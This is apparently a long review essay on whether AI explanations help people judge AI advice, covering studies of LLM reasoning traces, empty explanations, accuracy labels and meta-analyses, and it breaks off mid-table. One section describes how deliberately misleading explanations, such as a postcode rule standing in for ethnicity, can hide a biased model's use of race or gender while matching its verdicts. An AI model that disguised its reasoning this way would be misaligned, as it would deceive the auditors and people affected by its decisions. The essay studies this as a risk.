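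Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong. One group of 25 saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before giving its answer. Another 25 saw a justification that a different model had written afterwards to argue for the answer. After each problem, participants rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the traces and 83% of the justifications.

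So participants gave the higher rating to the text with the weaker link to the model's own process. Traces are an imperfect standard because, as Palod and colleagues point out, other research has found that they don't always describe the model's computation faithfully. The percentages are also rough, with 25 people in a group. A text written to persuade may be easier to follow than a raw trace, but if ease of reading drives such ratings, a fluent fake would probably do well in the three-display test too. Participants also judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't.

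People may recognise transparency better when they can compare displays side by side. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters choosing headlines with help from a language model. The suggestions came in 11 styles, some with a deliberately false explanation. When participants rated the suggestions one at a time, their trust didn't differ significantly between the styles. When they ranked the styles against each other, they put the false explanations below the others, except for a response whose only justification was a claim of careful thought.

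People may have ranked the false explanation lower without detecting that it was false, since an explanation that a model invents on request may just be less convincing. A loan officer normally sees one system's explanation at a time, so the one-at-a-time ratings are the better guide to what would happen at work.

### Empty explanations

Researchers call an explanation *placebic* if it has the form of a reason but gives the reader no new information. Eiband and colleagues tested such explanations in 2019 with a prototype app that recommended food. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that the placebic explanations raised people's trust and sense of understanding about as much as real ones did, although the study was small.

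Shymanski and colleagues ran their own version with chess. Online workers who knew the rules practised on up to ten puzzles, and an assistant recommended the best move when they went wrong. One group saw only the move. A second group also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous," which they already knew because the assistant had recommended it. A third group saw the move with an informative explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." (A fork attacks two pieces at once.) Everyone then tried to find the best moves in five test puzzles, with a bonus for avoiding mistakes.

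Participants found the empty explanations as satisfying as the informative ones and thought they explained just as much, but learned less from them. This is the clearest sign that people can fail to notice when an explanation is empty, because the informative group's better results show that the two kinds really did differ. However, each person saw only one kind, so nobody could compare the two. The researchers also wrote all the explanations by hand, so the experiment couldn't test whether people notice when an explanation misdescribes the model.

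The result also affects how to read other experiments. Many researchers compare their explanations with no explanation, but Shymanski and colleagues argue that nearly any explanation would score higher on satisfaction than none. They recommend an empty explanation as the baseline, much as drug trials use a placebo.

Some meaningless explanations do make people think less of a system. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 60-person study by Nourani and colleagues in which meaningless explanations made it harder for people to perceive how well the system performed. Shymanski and colleagues mention a related finding by Nourani's group that people think a model is less accurate when its explanations go against their expectations. A highlight on the wrong part of a picture contradicts what people can see, while an empty sentence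 contains nothing they could object to.

If people react mainly to that kind of clash, they are checking whether an explanation is plausible. Plausibility is a poor test of truth, because a faithful explanation of a bad model will often look odd and a false one can look sensible.

### Misleading explanations

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) made a classifier that labels defendants "risky" or "not risky" by rules that anyone can read, some of which use race and gender. One rule classifies African American men who don't pay rent as risky. They then generated an explanation of the classifier that refers to things such as earlier jail terms and missed court dates but never mentions race or gender.

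Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation than when they saw the real rules. If that figure is a ratio of two percentages, at most about 10% of those who read the rules trusted the classifier, since the other percentage can't exceed 100. The experts were thus quite able to recognise a biased model when they could read its rules, but they couldn't see that the explanation had left out the bias, because nothing on the screen showed that it was missing.

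A misleading explanation of this kind can even match the model's verdicts perfectly. The usual measure of a post-hoc explanation is its *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the explanation's rules give the same verdict as the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that full fidelity is no protection. Suppose that two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value, and that using x₂ is forbidden:

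model: approve if x₂ ≥ 0

explanation: approve if x₁ ≥ 0

The two rules agree on every case, so the explanation has 100% fidelity, but it uses the wrong feature. In lending, x₂ might stand for an applicant's ethnicity and x₁ for their postcode. In a city where each postcode has residents of only one ethnic group, a model that discriminates by ethnicity would appear to base its decisions on postcodes.

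Real features rarely match so exactly, and a second proof covers the general case. An explanation without the forbidden features exists whose rate of disagreement with the model is at most

L + 2ε_R + ε_A

Here L is the rate at which the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model. The term ε_R is the rate at which the best substitute model without the forbidden features disagrees with the original, and ε_A is the fidelity lost by also keeping those features out of an explanation of the substitute. If these values are 5%, 3% and 1%, the total is 5 + (2 × 3) + 1 = 12%, so a presentable explanation could match at least 88% of the biased model's verdicts.

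Software can sometimes detect deceptive AI explanations that people miss. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2022) altered the explanations of a text classifier and found in an experiment with 200 people that the altered versions could fool them. Machine-learning detectors with enough knowledge of the subject identified seemingly minor deceptions with over 80% accuracy, so the deception left traces that readers of individual explanations overlooked.

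A user who can experiment with the system may find such traces too. In *Trust in Transparency* (Sunny, 2025), seven acquaintances of the researcher each submitted ten invented loan applications to an AI system. One of them, a data science student, lowered the income from 30,000 to 25,000 and saw the verdict change to a refusal. At another point, the student complained that an explanation didn't reflect what the system had done. Results from seven acquaintances prove very little, but changing one input at a time is a sound method because it checks an explanation against the system's behaviour, which rereading the explanation can't do. Loan officers who have to assess each application as submitted can't run this test.

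An explanation can also mislead without anyone intending it. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which post-hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues warn that people readily trust systems that seem transparent, which leaves them vulnerable to any output that follows the field's advice on good explanations.

### Whether training or expertise helps

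Knowing how AI works might help people recognise a poor display. *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 students on an AI course with 53 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and lava. The robots moved identically because the same program controlled all three. It had learned a score for each possible action and always picked the action with the highest score.

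The robots differed only in how they described their moves. The first gave reasons in everyday language, which a separate system generated to sound like a person thinking aloud. The second just announced each move ("I will move right"). The third displayed the program's scores, but without labels, so viewers didn't know what the numbers meant or which action each belonged to. Only the third showed any of the real decision process, though even with labels, the scores wouldn't have shown why the program rated one action above another.

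Both groups ranked the robot with the numbers last for understandability, which is reasonable because the numbers had no labels. The AI students still ranked it as more intelligent than the robot that announced its moves. Many took the numbers as a sign that an algorithm was at work, although all three robots used the same algorithm. Some said the numbers would help them debug the robot, but admitted they couldn't interpret them. A small minority worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number.

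The untrained group was impressed for a different reason. One person judged the robot intelligent because its output made no sense to them. Training therefore gave people a better chance of decoding the numbers, but also more confidence in numbers they hadn't decoded. Ehsan and colleagues didn't ask participants which robot revealed its real workings, and labels might have changed the rankings, so the experiment is better evidence of how people interpret an unclear display than of how they would treat a clear one.

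Knowing the subject may help more than knowing about AI. *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 25 residents and 19 specialists in cardiology in Siena, Italy, read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. For each ECG, the doctors received a diagnosis and a written explanation, supposedly from an AI. There was no AI, and a cardiologist had written the explanations. Fourteen of the 20 diagnoses were right, and eight of the explanations were wrong or not fully relevant.

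The doctors rated how comprehensible, appropriate (relevant to the advice, plausible and correct) and useful each explanation was. Averaged over the three scales, correct explanations scored slightly higher than faulty ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Higher ratings were correlated with more changes of diagnosis in response to the system (0.57). The correlation was 0.52 for changes from a wrong diagnosis to a right one. For harmful changes it was 0.39, which was not statistically significant.

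Cabitza and colleagues use the term *white-box paradox* for the risk that a clear and persuasive explanation will mislead the people it is meant to help. Their title similarly suggests that an explanation may only paint the black box white without letting anyone see inside.

The experiment gives limited support for the paradox. With 20 cases, it could easily have missed a moderate difference in the ratings. The faulty explanations were also concentrated in the harder cases, with none in the five simple ones and four in the six most difficult, so doctors may have found them harder to judge for that reason alone. Experience may make people more sceptical, since residents rated the explanations more highly than specialists did, and only the residents' trust in AI rose significantly during the experiment.

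### Feeling that one understands

These ratings all depend on people's sense of whether they understand something, and that sense is unreliable. People often think they know how a device such as a lock works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested whether the illusion also applies to decisions, and whether it is stronger for decisions made by humans than for those made by algorithms.

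In three experiments with about 400 people each, participants rated how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm makes a certain decision, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half gave their rating straight away, and the other half first had to explain the process in detail.

| Decision | Human decider: rated at once | Human decider: rated after explaining | Algorithm: rated at once | Algorithm: rated after explaining |
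|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that a defendant reoffends | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Evaluating job applicants on video | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing disease from a scan | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People initially felt that they understood the judge, the recruiter and the radiologist much better than the algorithms. Having to explain the decision removed most of that gap. For the judge, it fell from 1.39 points to 0.19.

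Bonezzi and colleagues attribute this to projection, meaning that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does it the same way. Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, telling participants that predicting reoffending is easy made them more confident in their own judgement and increased the illusion for the judge but not for the algorithm. In the other, asking participants to list how they differed from a radiologist reduced the illusion about the radiologist.

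Nobody graded the written explanations, so the lower ratings show that participants lost confidence but don't measure what they knew. A stricter test would ask people to predict what a system will do, which a readable model can make easier. Even so, the results suggest why a fluent rationale might feel more transparent than a formula. If a system's explanation sounds like a person's, readers may fill its gaps with their own reasoning and mistake that for knowledge of the system. Bonezzi and colleagues didn't test this, but it would fit the high ratings for the justifications in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

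The illusion may also explain why people demand more transparency from algorithms than from other people. Bonezzi and colleagues mention the American defendant Eric Loomis, who appealed against his sentence because it relied partly on a risk algorithm whose workings were a trade secret. Judges often don't explain how they evaluate defendants either, but this seems to cause less concern.

### What people ask for and what they choose

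Professionals usually say they want transparent AI. In *Two sides of the same algorithm*, Webb, Whittaker and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten fertility professionals and regulators in Australia, and ten patients, about AI that grades embryos. Most of the professionals preferred transparent models. One said an opaque system "could be just making crap up" without their ever knowing. Specialists who score sleep recordings expressed a similar preference in an experiment.

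The professionals wanted different things, though. One valued opaque models because they might pick up signs that embryologists had never noticed, whereas a transparent model would only build on what people already know. Another didn't need complete transparency but wanted to know what the system was looking at, for quality control. That person had learned that the way staff set up the dish affects the score, and said that anyone unaware of this could be "led very astray". Two doubted that a truly transparent model exists. If they are right, some of their colleagues wanted something no supplier could deliver, and might accept a model that only seems transparent.

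People's choices are less consistent with a wish for transparency. In Chan's loan experiment, participants allocated a real interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classified as high risk. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one.

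Some of this was the deliberate avoidance described earlier. In a version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness, participants whose bonus depended on repayment were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those with neutral pay. The gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details. These participants evidently skipped the explanation because they expected it to reveal something real about the model.

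Chan's finding that people undervalue explanations comes from a second experiment, in which an AI labelled a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years on a full-time professional course. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants now knew to discount the label if it was based on the gap. Yet the amount they offered fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the experimenter walked them through the logic, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

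The interviews about embryos and the choices about loans involve different people and different stakes, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. Still, a person's stated preference for transparency is weak evidence that they will open an explanation, let alone recognise a good one.

The same difficulty arises when people choose between whole systems. In what economists call a "market for lemons", such as the used-car market, buyers can't tell good products from bad ones (the "lemons"). Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) recreated such a market with AI systems in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. In tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, participants could decide for themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were lemons.

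Without information about the systems, participants delegated too little when low-quality systems ("lemons") were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. When Erlei and colleagues displayed each system's accuracy, participants avoided lemons at high rates. They chose better systems without delegating more often, and this improvement was enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though it was smaller when lemons made up most of the market.

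One group saw each system's accuracy and data quality, which was enough to identify the good systems. They avoided the bad ones but still delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned around 20% less than they would have by delegating every decision.

People could use these labels even though they described how reliable a system was, not how it worked. Explanations may be a poor replacement for the labels. Erlei and colleagues cite experiments by Biermann and colleagues in which people struggled to judge an algorithm's quality before and after using it, and explanations could make the problem worse.

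### Useful without being complete

Hatherley and colleagues accept much of this evidence, including the finding on empty explanations, but still defend post-hoc explanations as useful approximations. One benefit they describe is *functional understanding*, a grasp of how a model's output depends on its input. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which post-hoc explanations helped people predict how the output would change when the input changed. A doctor who can make such predictions knows something true about the system and can better decide how much weight to give its advice.

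They also question the critics' standard, because medicine relies on human explanations, which are often biased and encourage overconfidence too. Bonezzi and colleagues' results complicate this reply by suggesting that people trust human reasons partly because of an illusion. Critics are inconsistent if they ban only the machine's explanations, but this doesn't show that either kind of explanation deserves the trust it receives.

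Whether functional understanding is enough depends on what the user wants to know. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's perfect-fidelity example, a reader who knew only the postcode rule could predict every verdict in ordinary cases, and so would pass a prediction test on them. That might be enough for an officer who wants to anticipate the system, but the rule would badly mislead an officer who wants to know whether the lender discriminates. The rule would also fail if someone of a different ethnic group moved into one of the postcodes, because the model would treat the newcomer differently from the neighbours, while the rule would predict the same verdict for both.

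Hatherley and colleagues therefore don't expect a single explanation to work on its own. They suggest combining several explanations of the same output and adding what other philosophers call institutional explanations, which cover who designed the system, how the designers tried to avoid bias, and why users should trust them. They would also tell users how reliable the system is and where it is known to fail.

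With these additions, users would rely partly on whoever vouches for the system to recognise whether it is transparent. That seems sensible, because readers can learn little about whether an explanation is true by looking at it. But whoever vouches for the system would need access to the model itself, because a lender could truthfully report that its explanations match 100% of the model's verdicts while still hiding the feature that matters.

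## Experiments with lay participants

In 2020 and 2021, several teams published experiments testing whether seeing how a system works helps ordinary people notice when its advice is wrong. Supporters of readable models had commonly expected that it would, because a person who knows the formula should see where it fails. The results were mostly disappointing, and they started the present debate.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

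Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Its four experiments had 3,800 participants in total and were pre-registered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a model.

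The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One version used two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) and another used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the weights. Others saw a black-box display, which showed only which features went into a box labelled "model". All participants saw all eight features of each apartment, and the researchers had built the two versions to give the same prices for nearly all the apartments in the test. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from the display, not the quality of the advice.

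In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the true price after each one. They then saw twelve more, of which only the last two were unusual. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate. About 250 of them had no model and only estimated prices. Because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, it overpriced small apartments that had several. Apartment 12, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1.5 million, with the bathrooms adding $1.05 million. Participants who could see the model's weights had enough information to find the mistake.

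People who saw the two-feature formula were much better than the others at guessing the model's predictions. The average error differed between groups by as much as $129,000, on apartments that sold for about $1.2 million. People who saw all eight weights did worst of the four groups, although they had the most complete view of their model.

On the ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple formula didn't follow the model more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. Every group with a model was more accurate than the people without one, but would have done better still by copying the model.

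On apartment 12, people who saw the weights corrected the model less than people who didn't. Those with the two-feature formula estimated $1.48 million on average, almost exactly the model's inflated price. On apartment 11, a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, the groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price, but those who saw the weights ended up further from the true price. People with no model came closest to the true price of that apartment.

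Hatherley and colleagues defended explanations partly because they help people predict what a model will do. In this experiment, a readable formula did help people predict the model's output, but they became worse at noticing its largest errors.

New York prices are unusual, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and divided the prices by ten to match typical American ones. The main results were the same, but one minor difference was no longer significant. At New York prices, people with the two-feature formula had expressed slightly more confidence in the model than those with the eight-feature black box (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale).

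The results differed in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated all twelve apartment prices before seeing any model and then went through the apartments again with its predictions. The weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards a prediction, didn't differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. On the two odd apartments, seeing the model's weights no longer did any detectable harm.

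### Whether too much information was to blame

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered two reasons for the change. One was information overload, in which a crowded screen draws attention away from the apartment itself. People in the third experiment had already studied each apartment on an uncluttered screen, so they were less likely to overlook the bathrooms. The other was anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen or produced. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's price still in view, and those who could read the formula had guessed high. In the third, they saw their own first estimate instead.

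A fourth experiment, with 800 people, separated the two. It removed that anchor by dropping the guessing step, and it used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a red warning above the odd apartments, which pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated prices than people who didn't. With the warning, both groups corrected the model more and did not differ significantly.

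So the harm doesn't depend on anchoring. It is less clear whether overload causes it. Two weights are not much to read, and if the amount of detail were the problem, eight weights should have done more harm than two. Yet in the first two experiments, the group that saw two weights came closest to the model's price for apartment 12. Anchoring could explain that result, because this group also guessed the model's price best, but overload still has little direct support.

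Seeing the arithmetic may have persuaded people that the price was right. Someone who sees three bathrooms at $350,000 each has an explanation for the high price, while someone who sees only the total may wonder where it came from. The effect of the warning is not evidence either way, because the warning told people both to look at the bathrooms and to adjust for them. That should help whether they had overlooked the problem or accepted the model's arithmetic. The researchers collected no data on people's reasoning while they worked, and acknowledge that they can't say whether those who corrected the model understood its mistake.

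The four experiments also tested error correction narrowly, using only three apartments in total, all overpriced for the same reason. Participants received a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50, so they earned nothing extra for checking carefully. Even so, a complete and truthful formula did not improve error correction in any of the experiments and made it worse in three.

### No advice, bare advice and explained advice

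In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked 300 participants to make yes-or-no judgements about real people from two well-known datasets. Half predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and half predicted whether a person in census records had a high income. Within each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation.

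The explanation was an *anchor*, a rule that lists a few features that determine the model's prediction almost regardless of the other features. For a defendant, it might list only age and number of earlier offences. Each participant judged 50 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

On the census task, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, people with the AI's prediction were more accurate than people without it. Adding the explanation made no significant difference. On the reoffending task, neither the prediction nor the explanation helped significantly. People were right 63.7% of the time on their own and the AI only about 69% of the time, so it could improve their accuracy only a little.

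The researchers also counted right and wrong advice separately. Participants agreed with right predictions more often than wrong ones, and explanations didn't significantly change this. This is only weak evidence that participants could tell right advice from wrong, because they gave no answer before seeing the advice and may have reached many of the right answers on their own. The comparison between advice with and without explanations doesn't have this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to see one or the other.

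Few people did better than their AI. On the reoffending task, 10 of the 50 people who saw only predictions did, compared with 3 of the 50 who also saw explanations. On the census task, nobody who saw only predictions did better, and one person who also saw explanations did. These counts are too small to show that explanations did harm, but they give no sign of the hoped-for partnership in which a person and an AI correct each other's mistakes.

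Alufaisan and colleagues say that a lack of statistical power doesn't explain their result. That is fair for moderate effects. But with 50 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation, or about six percentage points of accuracy in their data. It could easily have missed a benefit of one or two points.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) cites other early work, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), as evidence that explanations can make people more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The experiments used questions from the American law-school admission test and reviews of books and beers. Some participants saw how confident the AI was, while others saw reasons for its top answer or its top two. Experts wrote these reasons in some versions, and the AI generated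 them in others.

### Separate results for right and wrong advice

Two experiments published in 2026 examined right and wrong advice separately, and both found that explanations had an effect mainly when the advice was wrong.

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 218 people interested in personnel selection rated how suitable six applicants were for a job. They saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw an explanation of each score. The researchers measured how far participants' ratings were from the algorithm's, which allows for partial agreement as well as full acceptance or rejection.

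People deviated more from wrong scores than from accurate ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate, but people who saw explanations stayed closer to the wrong ones. In the four-outcome table, this means that explanations increased over-reliance and hardly changed reliance on good advice, so people discriminated less well between accurate and wrong scores.

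The researchers had expected the opposite, that an explanation would draw attention to the clash between a strong CV and a weak score, and that the surprise would make people look again. Surprise did seem to matter, since people who found a score at odds with their expectations trusted the system less. But the explanations didn't make people more surprised. As with the bathrooms, the reasons may have made a faulty score easier to accept.

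Every wrong score in this experiment was too low, and people might react differently to an algorithm that overrates a weak applicant. Half the advice was wrong, far more than most employers would tolerate. The paper appeared in 2026, but the team collected its data in the late summer of 2022, before chatbots had made AI advice an everyday experience.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for the reasons behind such results. In their online experiment, 200 people sorted items by price with an AI's help, and some saw which features contributed to each recommendation. The researchers tracked *positive consultations*, in which a person switches from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one, and *negative consultations*, in which a person switches from a right first answer to the AI's wrong one.

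Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this had opposing effects on negative consultations, in which people give up a right answer for a wrong one. The direct effect was fewer negative consultations. But people who found the system more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with more negative consultations. The researchers found no comparable effects on positive consultations.

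This plausibly explains why experiments on explanations disagree. If an explanation helps people examine the advice but also makes them feel they don't need to, small differences in the task could determine which effect is stronger. However, the evidence for the separate steps is weaker than the evidence for the explanations' overall effect. The researchers assigned explanations at random but couldn't assign trust or a sense of responsibility, so people who trust the system more may differ in other ways that also make them more likely to accept its mistakes.

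### Whether people read the explanations

Results may be weak simply because participants ignore the explanations. People who do paid tasks online have good reason to work fast. Alufaisan and colleagues' participants typically finished 60 cases (10 practice and 50 test) in 18 minutes, or about 18 seconds per case, including the time to rate their confidence and see the right answer.

Adding an explanation didn't meaningfully lengthen participants' response times. The timing was precise enough to detect some extra reading, since people took 1.6 seconds longer per case on the census task, probably because each case listed more facts. If most of them had also read the explanation, their response times should have increased. But they might have read the explanation and skimmed the facts, which would leave the total time about the same.

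Their comments at the end suggest that some did pay attention. Of the 100 people who saw explanations, 25 described combining the AI with the facts of the case, compared with 14 of the 100 who saw bare predictions. Fewer people mentioned relying mainly on the facts in the group with explanations (34) than in the group without (46). These comments are a rough guide, as a quarter of each group left nothing the researchers could classify.

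Inattention can't fully explain the results of the apartment experiments. People who saw the two-feature formula could predict the model's prices far better than people who didn't, so many of them must have read it. Some also seem to have absorbed it. In a small side experiment, people saw the model after each apartment, and those shown the simple formula began to make first estimates closer to the model's, before seeing its price for the next apartment. Hunsicker and colleagues' explanations also changed people's ratings, so at least some people must have paid attention to them.

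So people appear to skip some explanations and learn from others, and they can still miss an error after reading one. Other experiments showed the explanation automatically, but in Chan's loan experiment people had to choose to see it, and fewer than half did. Explanations that users must click to see may therefore have less effect, good or bad, than these studies suggest.

### Telling people how accurate the system is

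Researchers often count accuracy figures as a form of transparency, although these figures don't show how a system works. Experiments on accuracy figures can therefore look like evidence about explanations.

*Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024) reports on 645 people without medical training who searched mammograms for cancer after a short training session. Each person saw 200 images, 12 of which contained a cancer. In six of the seven groups, a simulated AI drew a red box around suspicious areas. It boxed 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, depending on the group, and three of these six groups were told the percentage in advance. The seventh group had no aid.

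Telling people the figure made them more willing to report a cancer and worse at separating cancerous from healthy images, as measured by sensitivity (d′). In this experiment d′ does not measure how well people separated right from wrong advice. The figure increased false alarms at the 33% and 67% levels but made no difference to them at 83%. It did not change how many cancers people missed at any level.

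The percentages cover only the 12 images with a cancer, so they are easy to misread. The aid also put boxes on 47 healthy images in every group. The table, calculated from the number of images of each type, shows how often an image with a box had a cancer.

| Share of cancers boxed | Boxes that marked a cancer | Cancer present when there was a box | Cancer present when there was no box |
|---|---|---|---|
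| 33% | 4 of 55 | 8 of 55 (15%) | 4 of 145 (3%) |
| 67% | 8 of 57 | 10 of 57 (18%) | 2 of 143 (1%) |
| 83% | 10 of 58 | 11 of 58 (19%) | 1 of 142 (1%) |

Even with the "83%" aid, about five boxes in six were wrong. But the "33%" aid was more useful than it sounds, because an image with a box was five times as likely to contain a cancer as an image without one. The absence of a box was therefore evidence against cancer.

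Kunar and colleagues mention that people who heard a low figure may have stopped using the aid. They would then have lost the reassurance of an unboxed image. This could explain why the groups that knew the figure made about as many false alarms as the group with no aid, while the group that used the 33% aid without knowing the figure made fewer. Kunar and colleagues also suggest that the figure may have led people to trust the aid too much. This seems less likely, because 83% should have encouraged more trust than 33%, yet the 83% figure had no effect on false alarms.

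Nobody asked the participants what they thought of the aid, so this remains a guess. The effects were small, and the team hadn't pre-registered the study. Still, the study shows that a true figure can mislead people if it measures something other than what they need to know. Someone looking at a red box needs to know how often boxes are right, but the 83% is how often cancers get a box.

Showing accuracy figures worked better in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024). Participants read transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and two were lying. They guessed which one was honest, saw the choice of the language model GPT-4, and could then keep their answer or switch. The researchers selected transcripts to create advisers that were right in one, two or three cases out of five. Some participants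 knew their adviser's score and others didn't. Participants earned a $3 bonus if they were right on one randomly chosen transcript.

| Adviser's accuracy | Switched, score hidden | Switched, score shown | Change in own accuracy, score hidden | Change in own accuracy, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

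The switching rates are shares of all answers, including those where the person and the AI already agreed. The changes compare people's final answers with their first ones. Only the five-point loss and the two ten-point gains were statistically significant.

When the score was hidden, people switched about equally often whichever adviser they had. On average, they expected the adviser to be right 60% of the time, which was accurate only for the best one. Showing the score corrected this expectation for the two weaker advisers, so people with those advisers switched less often.

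The evidence that seeing the adviser's score protected people from the worst adviser is weaker than the table suggests. The two groups with that adviser finished with almost the same accuracy, 26% with the score hidden and 25% with it shown. The group that didn't know the score happened to start about six points higher, so it had more right answers to lose.

The score also failed to prevent some obvious mistakes. With three contestants, an adviser that is right 20% of the time is worse than a random guess, but people who knew the score still adopted its answers 14% of the time. People who knew that the best adviser was right 60% of the time could have matched that by always following it, but they were right only 46% of the time. By themselves, participants were right about 37% of the time on those transcripts but rated their own chances at about 60%, so the adviser seemed no better than they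 were. Erlei and colleagues' participants also kept too many decisions for themselves when they knew the system was good.

In both experiments, the figure seems to have changed how much people used the AI overall. Using it less was sensible when the adviser did worse than guessing, but probably harmful when the aid's boxes were informative. Neither figure could help people decide which box or answer to doubt, because it was the same for every case.

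### Pooling the experiments

Individual experiments are often too small to detect modest benefits, so researchers have combined their results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), the most recent attempt, is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies used separate groups of participants and measured the share of right answers on classification tasks, which excludes experiments that ask for a number, such as the price of an apartment or the suitability of an applicant.

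People who had an AI with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Most of the improvement came from the AI's predictions. Explanations added 0.09 standard deviations compared with predictions alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants). If people's scores vary as much as they did in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, this equals about one percentage point of accuracy. A single experiment would need more than 1,900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this difference.

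Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag graded each study for risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment, participants dropped after assignment and selective reporting. In studies at low risk, explanations added 0.05, which was not statistically significant. They added 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Only four studies were at high risk, so 0.28 is a rough figure, but the trend is what one would expect if weak methods inflated the results. Without those four, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15).

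The type of explanation didn't account for the differences between studies. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the prediction. Haag found no significant difference between the three types.

Four years earlier, Schemmer and colleagues had analyzed only 11 comparisons with 999 observations. They found that explanations added 0.07 to bare AI advice, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30, and concluded that there was no evidence of an effect. Haag's estimate is almost identical but more precise, which is why Haag reports a significant benefit and Schemmer and colleagues do not. The two analyses share some experiments, so they don't independently confirm each other.

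Schemmer and colleagues count displays of the system's confidence as explanations, while some of Haag's bare-advice groups saw a confidence score. Haag's choice is closer to the question of whether reasons help, because a confidence score isn't a reason. It also makes the test harder for explanations, because they have to improve on advice that already comes with a useful warning.

Some explanations can help even though the average effect is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, for example, explanations that highlighted a path made hard answers easy to check and reduced over-reliance.

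Neither meta-analysis can show whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong, because both pool only accuracy. The next table illustrates this with a person who follows 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice on a yes-or-no task, then adds three hypothetical explanations.

| Display | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | d′ | Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time |
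|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare advice | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | 72% | 60% |
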